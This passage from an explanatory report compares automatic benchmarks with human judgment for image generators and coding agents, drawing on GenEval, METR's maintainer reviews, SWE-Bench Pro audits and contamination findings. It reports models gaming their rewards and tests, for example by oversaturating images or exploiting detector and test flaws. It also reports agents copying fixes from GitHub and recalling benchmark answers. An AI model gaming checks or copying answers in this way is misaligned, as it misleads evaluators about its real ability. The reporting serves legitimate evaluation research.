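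Another benchmark, WISE, uses prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as what people traditionally eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, and the overall score weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The "added penalty" rows show results for a remedy called ArtifactReward.

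| Janus-Pro model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, detector reward | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| 1B, detector reward and added penalty | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, detector reward | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| 7B, detector reward and added penalty | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.494 |

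The small model trained on the detector scored higher than the original model on all three ratings, including aesthetics, which had got worse on the other measures. The weighting can't explain this disagreement, but the different prompts and judge might. GPT-4o may rate a picture as more realistic and attractive when it can identify what the picture shows. A weak generator often produces pictures that are hard to identify, so rewarding recognisable objects could improve its pictures overall even as the scenes become plainer.

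The larger model fits this explanation. It was already much better at matching prompts before training and had less to gain. Its consistency, which the checks measure, rose by about 1 point out of 100, while its realism fell by 3. These changes nearly cancelled once weighted, so the overall score was 0.469 both before and after training. The results come from two sizes of one model, judged by another model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

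ArtifactReward adds a second reward for pictures without visible faults. A vision-language model looks at each image and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no":

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues automatically improved the wording of the question given to the vision-language model, without retraining the model. They used about 200 example pictures, and a language model proposed changes after each round of mistakes. The final question includes instructions to look for odd lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. With this question, the vision-language model picked the clean picture in 80% of the pairs.

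Adding this reward to the detector's raised realism by 14.5 points for the small model and 11 points for the large one, without lowering consistency. In a 7B model trained on HPS, ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 but lowered aesthetics from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because the colours became less intense. When trained on HPS and the detector together, without ArtifactReward, the 7B model scored 0.516 overall on WISE, compared with 0.451 for HPS alone and 0.469 for the detector alone, though it still produced malformed objects.

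### People's judgments of the trained models

The Flow-GRPO paper lacks human judgments, but Bhatnagar's study provides them on whether the pictures are correct. It uses 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, some with harder combinations of familiar objects and some with objects the detector can't recognize. Two automatic judges also scored the images, and an image had to pass both to count as correct. By this measure, the original model got 41.2% of single images right and the trained model 68.0%.

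People also put the trained model to a harder test by comparing it with drawing many images from the original model and keeping the best one. In one check, labellers looked through up to eight of the original's images for a correct one. They found one for 51.9% of the 79 prompts that specify a position, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92.4%. On the other prompts, three images from the original included a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct (76.2% against 75.9%). The labellers' judgments therefore confirm that training improved correctness, and that it did so most for position.

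The gain from training can be small when prompts go beyond those used in training. For prompts with two counts, such as three books and four bottles, labellers accepted only 18.3% of the trained model's images, compared with 36.7% when a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original model. This may be because each training prompt contained only one count, but Bhatnagar did not test that explanation.

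On prompts with familiar objects, GenEval's official code and the version used in training passed 81% to 86% of the trained model's images that people had labelled correct, but only 56% to 70% of the correct images picked from the original model. As a result, the trained model led by 10 to 17 points on these checks but by only 6 or 7 in people's labels. Kamath and colleagues' audit found that GenEval underrated newer generators by a growing margin. Training on GenEval reduces this underrating, because the model learns to make pictures that the checks recognise. Part of the rise in the score therefore comes from less underrating rather than from more correct pictures.

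The difference is greatest on prompts that mention colours, where Bhatnagar's own detector-based judge shares a colour classifier with the training reward. Replacing the classifier did not remove the difference. Detectors find larger objects more easily, but objects in the trained model's pictures are smaller on average, covering 17% of the image compared with 30%, so larger objects do not explain the difference either.

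Training also made the pictures less varied. By one measure, 32 images generated from the same prompt contained the equivalent of 3.1 clearly different pictures after training, down from 4.3 before. This would probably bother people who want several pictures to choose from, though it may not matter to those who want one correct picture.

Bhatnagar's labellers marked statements such as "the laptop is green" as true or false, so their verdicts don't measure whether they liked a picture. The closest evidence on that comes from *The Image as Its Own Reward*, in which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 evaluators compare images side by side for aesthetics, match with the prompt and image quality. One model in the study was a version of Stable Diffusion 3 trained with Flow-GRPO to write requested words correctly. The training raised its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but the evaluators rated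 its pictures below the original model's on both aesthetics and image quality.

This model seems to have been trained without the KL penalty, because Mao and colleagues report a separate version with the penalty that reached only 0.80. They conclude that the penalty is hard to tune, since a strong one holds back learning and a weak one fails to prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 with a penalty, which they found slows learning, so the 0.80 may partly reflect a shorter run. Either way, the human ratings show what can go wrong without the penalty, but not whether people would notice any loss in a model trained with a well-chosen one.

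Mao and colleagues' remedy is a reward that combines text accuracy with the image's similarity to a reference picture that Qwen-Image made for the same prompt. The model trained this way also reached 0.91, and evaluators preferred its aesthetics to those of the Flow-GRPO model in 85.3% of comparisons. Against the untrained original, it won 77.6% of comparisons on matching the prompt but did slightly worse on aesthetics.

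Another version used no checker. A small classifier, built on a vision model called DINOv2, learns to tell the reference pictures from the generator's own, and the generator is rewarded when the classifier labels its pictures as references. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of this model to the original's in 72.4% of comparisons. Its GenEval score also rose, from 0.61 to 0.69, although no part of the reward counted objects or checked positions. Improving the whole picture thus improved the checkable part somewhat, but far less than training on the checks does. Some of the gain may come from imitating Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, although evaluators preferred this model to one trained directly on the reference pictures.

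The evaluators did not compare a GenEval-trained model with the model it was trained from. That comparison would be easy to run with the released Flow-GRPO model, and it would test transfer more directly than any of the automatic measures do.

Evidence from human raters elsewhere in this field is often limited. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the training reward separate from the models that judge the results, but its human evaluation relied on one annotator, who was also an author. *HPSv3++* (2026) has a better design. Two copies of Qwen-Image went through the same Flow-GRPO training and differed only in the preference model that supplied the reward. On 100 prompts, 12 people preferred the copy trained on the newer preference model in 77.5% of comparisons. The study shows that the choice of reward affects which images people prefer, but it does not compare either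 copy with Qwen-Image before this training.

### Preference models as rewards

An alternative is to use a preference model's score as the reward, but an image generator can learn to exploit that model's mistakes too. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on the preference model HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark, even as the scores kept rising. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without a KL penalty, image quality held up by their measures, but pictures from different starting noise came out nearly identical.

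The HPSv2 result also gives reason to doubt the quality scores themselves. The oversaturated model scored higher than the original model on ImageReward, PickScore and Aesthetic Score, none of which was used as its reward. It scored lower, 58.8 against 61.3, on a test of how well pictures match detailed prompts. Because three seemingly independent quality scores can all rise while the pictures get visibly worse, the small gains in the Flow-GRPO table are harder to trust.

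Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the way Flow-GRPO calculates advantages. Preference models often give nearly identical scores to similar pictures. Suppose four images score 0.302, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.300. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as in the giraffe example, where the best image had the right count and the worst was off by two. Training therefore gives as much weight to a difference that may be noise, or a slight bias towards bright colours, as to a real mistake. They call this an *illusory advantage*.

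To fix this, they have a model compare the images in a group two at a time and use each image's share of wins as its reward. On their test of detailed prompts, the model trained this way scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the one trained on UnifiedReward, and they saw neither the oversaturation nor the darkness. The calculation still divides by the standard deviation, so if four images win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the best one has an advantage of 1.34, however small the real differences are. The improvement probably comes from more reliable judgments of which image is better, since the updates are hardly smaller.

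Some developers now combine both kinds of reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million public arena votes covering more than 100 image generators. The model captures general appeal but does not explicitly check whether the picture follows the prompt. The developers therefore add one score for including what the prompt requests, another for leaving out what it doesn't request, and a penalty for forms of reward hacking they had already observed.

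## Code that passes its tests, reviewed by project maintainers

When someone proposes a change to a software project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it or asks for more work. Code is therefore a good area for comparing automatic checks with human judgment, because maintainers already judge changes as a whole in their ordinary work and know what depends on their decisions.

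### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 Python tasks that includes the type-hint example. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and that the project later fixed. An AI agent gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the files, and a program then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees:

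- *Fail-to-pass* tests come from the human fix. They fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so a change that passes them counts as solving the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix. If one of them fails, the agent's change has broken something else.

A change succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. In one task, the function `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on that input and checks the result, so a tidy repair and a clumsy one get the same score if both pass.

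To choose the 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests might reject a valid solution. It focused much more on tests that fail good code than on tests that pass bad code, which developers could report in a free-text field.

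### The pilot of 2025

METR's pilot, which produced the emoji example, used 18 tasks from two large projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, excluding runs in which it had found the human solution online, and judged none fit to merge.

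| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. Apart from faults in core function, they were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed. The agent seems to have been about as likely to document a change that worked as one that didn't. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that passed, a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

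The right-hand column has only four changes, so 25% means one change. If half of all such code were fit to merge, a reviewer would still reject all four about one time in 16. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects are unusually strict about tests and documentation, so the agent might have done better on other projects.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

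METR (2026) dealt with several of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

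The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR took the changes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs and removed leftover debugging files. Each maintainer worked on GitHub, as usual, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem arose. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted each change or asked for more work, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the change had got towards being mergeable.

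METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. This was generous to the agents, since in the pilot all four changes that passed the official tests had too few tests of their own.

The main analysis uses maintainer reviews only for changes that passed the official tests, and assumes maintainers would reject every change that failed. To check this assumption, maintainers also reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid change had failed the tests. OpenAI has since found many more faulty tests among the tasks that models often fail, so the assumption probably leads to a slight underestimate of how many of the agents' changes maintainers would accept.

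### The human baseline and the level gap

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. In this second review, they accepted 68% of them. The rejected changes were mostly close, since the maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

METR divides the acceptance rate for AI code by this baseline:

adjusted merge rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

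Maintainers accept 68% of the human changes, so if they accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the five models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted merge rates (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

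The standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, the human acceptance rate, which was estimated from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

To test whether maintainers were rejecting changes only over finishing touches, METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were again roughly half their test scores.

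The gap looks even larger when expressed as a *time horizon*, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate to get some of them.

### Why the trend gap is weak evidence

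METR also fitted a straight line to each set of scores by the models' release dates. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. That difference could be due to chance, since an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Data | Level gap (standard error) | Trend gap per year (standard error) |
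|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is clear in every row, but the trend gap depends on which data are included. The "leading models" row leaves out GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark when it came out. Dropping it cuts the trend gap to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error three times as large. In scikit-learn, the trend gap reverses because merge rates rose faster than test scores. The standard errors also don't account for the choice of these five models, and a different five might have produced a different trend.

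Even a well-established trend gap would not show that passing code was getting worse. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing code, 58% after adjustment, a 28-point rise in test scores would have raised the merge rate by 16 points, leaving a trend gap of 12. METR found a slightly smaller gap, about 10 points. The newer models produced more passing code, and as far as these data can show, maintainers accepted about the same share of it as they did from older models.

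### What the maintainers objected to

Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else, although every test had passed. Tests are supposed to catch code that doesn't work, and better tests would catch more of it, but even thorough tests of function would miss verbose code.

The mixture changed from model to model:

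- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of tasks with an acceptable change rose a lot. So did the number of passing changes that maintainers rejected for faulty core function.
- Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the share that maintainers accepted. But on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, its only fault was code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.
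- GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in code quality. Maintainers reviewed 61 of its passing changes, compared with 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5, so the tests had hardly told the three apart.

Some of these objections could become tests. *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, gives each task a test of function and a separate test for a requirement that a reviewer might impose. Each task also includes a sample repair that passes the first test and fails the second, which shows that the second test checks something the first does not. For qualities that are harder to test, *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to grade code against a written rubric.

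### Did merge rates stop rising?

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, infers from METR's merge rates that language models had not become better programmers for over a year, a much bleaker conclusion than METR drew. It interprets the rates as showing one jump towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that.

To support this, the post compares three descriptions of the data: a steady upward line, a single step, and no change. It leaves out one model, fits each description to the other four, predicts the missing model's merge rate, and repeats this for each model. The no-change description predicted merge rates best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

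Taking square roots gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points. A merge rate of about 23% on 95 tasks has a standard error of around 4 points, or 6 after adjustment. With only five models, one merge rate a few points too high or too low could change the order of the descriptions.

The method also penalizes sloping lines when there are so few points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and the other four models came out between February and September 2025. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the line has to be extended back eight months from four models that span only seven, so small errors in those four become a large error in the prediction. A flat line does not have this problem. The step has a worse problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from before the step, and leaving it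 out removes the only data for fitting the earlier level.

"No change" also did better than the step in the test, even though Entropic Thoughts describes a jump in the chart and METR describes a large increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If "no change" does better even when there was probably a large increase, the test can hardly rule out a smaller rise later.

The post has a point, because these data don't establish that merge rates rose between February and September 2025. Anyone who sees steady progress in METR's fitted line is relying heavily on the oldest model. But seven months of releases cannot show that progress stopped for over a year. The author concedes that later models may be better and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

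### Limits of the maintainer study

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and suggests that a future study compare how long people and agents take to finish a change.

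The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Projects normally run automatic tests and formatting checks on every proposed change, but METR could not run these on the old versions of the code. The maintainers knew only that the changes had passed a set of tests. They may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their projects had merged them years before. If that made them more lenient towards those changes, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

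Blinding matters here because reviewers may judge a change more harshly if they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed a project's automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. The maintainers in METR's study did not know who had written each change, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

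For the same reason, merge decisions in everyday projects are hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some maintainers objected that a fix didn't work or that the change was far too large, while others refused AI code on principle or wrote only that it looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the changes without comment.

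Everyday maintainers can also be more lenient than METR's. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the refactoring changes it studied. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks for poor style and likely errors. The merge rate isn't comparable with METR's 39%, because the tasks differ and reviewers could know an agent was involved. But the merged changes with new warnings suggest that people will often accept code with visible flaws when the change is useful to them.

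### Code from newer models

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where the study appeared, listed no repeat with newer models. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its setup for running agents in February 2026, so newer results from that source would differ in setup as well as model. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cognition, which makes coding agents, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode from criteria that maintainers wrote.

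The most detailed evidence on 2026 models comes from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They used no human reviewers, but they measured one thing reviewers complain about, unneeded edits. They studied 18 models that solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks they attempted in SWE-bench Verified. They took 6,728 changes that had passed the tests, undid each block of edits separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

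Reviewers dislike long-winded code, and the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. However, most of the extra edits were tests (61%) and documentation (13%), which agents in METR's pilot had often neglected. In the code itself, an average of 88.7% of the agents' blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. When Goel and colleagues also took account of behaviour that the tests don't cover, the developers led by 4.5 points instead.

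The tests that agents wrote were useful too. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the repaired code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's official tests. METR's instruction to ignore missing tests would probably make less difference when agents write tests like these.

Across the 18 models, the share of tasks solved was almost unrelated to the share of code that was needed, with a rank correlation of −0.10. On DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents build larger features, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The share of needed code is one narrow aspect of quality, and a program measured it.

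### Test passing, instruction following and preference

Reviewers in both METR studies objected to code that ignored a project's conventions. Many conventions are easy to state as instructions and easy to check. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked in *SWE-IF* whether following them helps explain which models people prefer. The paper was first titled *Vibe Checker*, after "vibe coding", in which people ask a model for code and keep asking for changes until the result feels right.

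One study tested 31 models on 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, with five instructions added to each. The instructions came from a set of 30 written for the study, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. One limits lines to 79 characters, another limits the number of branches in a function, and another requires a particular style of documentation.

In the everyday tasks, Claude Opus 4 followed 85.6% of individual instructions but followed all five in only 46.8% of tasks. Independent failures would explain nearly all of this drop, since an 85.6% chance of following each instruction gives a 46% chance of following all five (0.856⁵).

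Extra instructions also made many models worse at passing the original tests, although none of the instructions called for the code to behave differently. With five instructions, o4-mini's pass rate on the everyday tasks fell from 52.3% to 47.3%. Averaged over all models, the pass rate fell by about 6% of its starting value when the instructions came all at once, and by 9.3% when they came one at a time as requests to edit the code. Claude Opus 4 did slightly better with all five instructions at once than with none, so extra instructions don't always lower the pass rate.

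Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' scores with their coding ratings on LMArena, which come from more than 800,000 votes. They combined the two scores with a weight α between 0 and 1:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × test passing

On the everyday tasks, the combined score matched the ratings best with α at 0.4 and matched the ranking of the models best with α at 0.7. Instruction following alone predicted that ranking better than test passing alone, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On contest problems, test passing was the better predictor, which seems reasonable because people mainly want a contest solution to work.

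GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much weaker model, show why passing tests was a poor guide to voters' ratings on the everyday tasks. GPT-5 passed the tests on 46.5% of the tasks and Haiku on 46.6%, but voters rated GPT-5 almost 100 points higher. The models did differ in instruction following, since GPT-5 followed 82% of the instructions when given five and Haiku followed 64%.

The combined score's advantage is less impressive than it sounds. The search over α includes 0 and 1, so the best combination cannot do worse than either score alone, and the researchers chose α using the same models they report results on. They say that the combination wins by a clear margin and that the result holds with other settings, but nobody has shown that the same weights would predict the ratings of later models.

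The correlation also doesn't show that voters care about line length. As with image generators, better developers tend to improve many skills together, so training a model to satisfy the 30 checks might raise its instruction score without making people like its code more. The votes mostly concern short pieces of code in a chat, which a reader can judge without knowing the conventions of a large project, so they can't substitute for a maintainer's review.

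## What the rise in coding benchmark scores measures

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 software projects, and as before, an agent's change must pass hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the share of these tasks that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The obvious explanation for the higher scores is that the models became much better at software engineering. Scores could also rise if the models got better at satisfying faulty tests or had access to the answers, or if developers trained them heavily on similar tasks.

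### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's audit began with an automatic filter that analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then had two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%).

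Most of the faults were of four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* require details that the task never mentions, like the function name in the type-hint example.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out a requirement that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- *Misleading prompts* contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.

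*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers, then withdrew the recommendation only months later, in July 2026. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Strict tests and poor prompts lower scores by making good solutions fail, while low-coverage tests raise scores by letting bad code pass. Both reviews found more faults that lower scores, with low coverage the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. But the filter relied partly on failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes bad code doesn't produce a failed attempt, so the audit may have missed some faults that raise scores.

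Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. By their classification, 403 of these had faults that make correct solutions fail, 56 had faults that make a task too easy or let incomplete solutions pass, and 21 fit neither group. The 403 overstates how much more common the first kind of fault is, because more than half of those tasks had problems only in the grading setup, such as running far more tests than necessary, and many of these problems may never have changed a result. One task that let incomplete solutions pass asked for a cache, which stores data for reuse. Its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

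The data company Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model judge attempts at 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of all attempts. These reports agree only if both percentages are shares of all attempts, in which case the tests understated the models' success rate by 15.5 percentage points.

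### How faulty tasks change levels and trends

Suppose an older model can really solve 30% of tasks, a newer one can solve 90%, and 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Suppose also that each model is as good at the faulty tasks as at the sound ones. The scores below are invented for this example.

| Faulty tasks | Older model | Newer model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 30% reject every solution | 21 | 63 | 42 |
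| 30% accept every solution | 51 | 93 | 42 |

Tests that are too strict lower the level and tests that are too lenient raise it, but both make the rise smaller. In general, if a share *r* of tasks rejects every solution, a share *a* accepts every solution, and the model can really solve a share *q*, then

score = a + (1 − r − a) × q

Each extra point of real ability adds only 1 − r − a points to the score, or 0.7 in this example. A fixed set of faults therefore can't produce a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, and would make the score understate any real improvement. GenEval's errors likewise made image generators' progress look smaller than it was.

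The trend is exaggerated only if newer models get past faults in the benchmark that stopped older ones. If a newer model can still solve only 30% of tasks on its own, but has seen the answers to all the tasks with overly strict tests, it would score 51 instead of 21, a rise of 30 points with no improvement in skill.

Something like this must have happened to some extent on SWE-Bench Pro. If we leave out the low-coverage tasks, the two reviews found that 23% to 25% of the benchmark had faults that make good solutions fail. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a few dozen tasks that the reviewers considered unfair. Some of these passes may be luck or good guesses, since a strict test rejects many correct solutions but not necessarily all of them.

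### Copied and remembered solutions

Because the tasks come from public projects, an agent with internet access can look up the original fix. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth 15.6 points on the benchmark. They also describe another team's repaired version of the benchmark, which blocked such leaks. On that version, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed, a net loss of 23 points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

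Even if the model that scored 80.3% had copied on this scale and the model that scored 23.3% had copied nothing, copying would account for only 16 to 23 points of the 57-point rise.

Results on the repaired benchmark also suggest that most of the rise is real. Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks, rewrote unclear instructions, cut off internet access and graded each change in a fresh copy of the project. Whenever they rewrote an instruction after the engineers' review, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and even Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model, solved 87.2%. These scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, because the new instructions state details that agents previously had to guess. Dan and colleagues also did not test a model from the start of the eight months,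 so the size of the rise on the repaired tasks is unknown.

Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. *Contamination* means that a model has seen test material before the test, and OpenAI found a lot of it on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

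- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug in a SymPy function, but the tests come from a fix for three bugs, so a model that repairs the bug it was told about still fails.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, it provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient.

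GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote from memory that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could easily have produced that rise, but this doesn't prove it did, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved.

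OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI gives examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized.

A model that remembers a fix may also have been able to solve the task without it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) separates whether solutions were available for training from whether an agent could reach them during the test. It found that many benchmarks were susceptible to contamination but confirmed fewer incidents. In February, OpenAI found that contamination was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro and that no model could reproduce a complete fix, though the tasks have remained public since then.

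### Practice on the same kind of task

Developers also build training tasks in the same format as these benchmarks. Models that practise on thousands of such tasks should become better at fixing well-described problems, a real skill that may help less with vaguer requests. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions average 4,614 characters, more than twice as long as DeepSWE's. The leading models are often close together on public leaderboards, but GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, 16 points ahead of the next model. Models that score similarly on one kind of task can evidently score differently on another.

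Scores also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models scored higher with OpenAI's own scaffold than with a bare command line. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. Comparing an old model on a basic scaffold with a new model on a well-suited one would therefore overstate how much the model itself improved.

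No study has measured how much of the rise came from targeted practice. One alternative is to look at what happens when developers use the models in their own work.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

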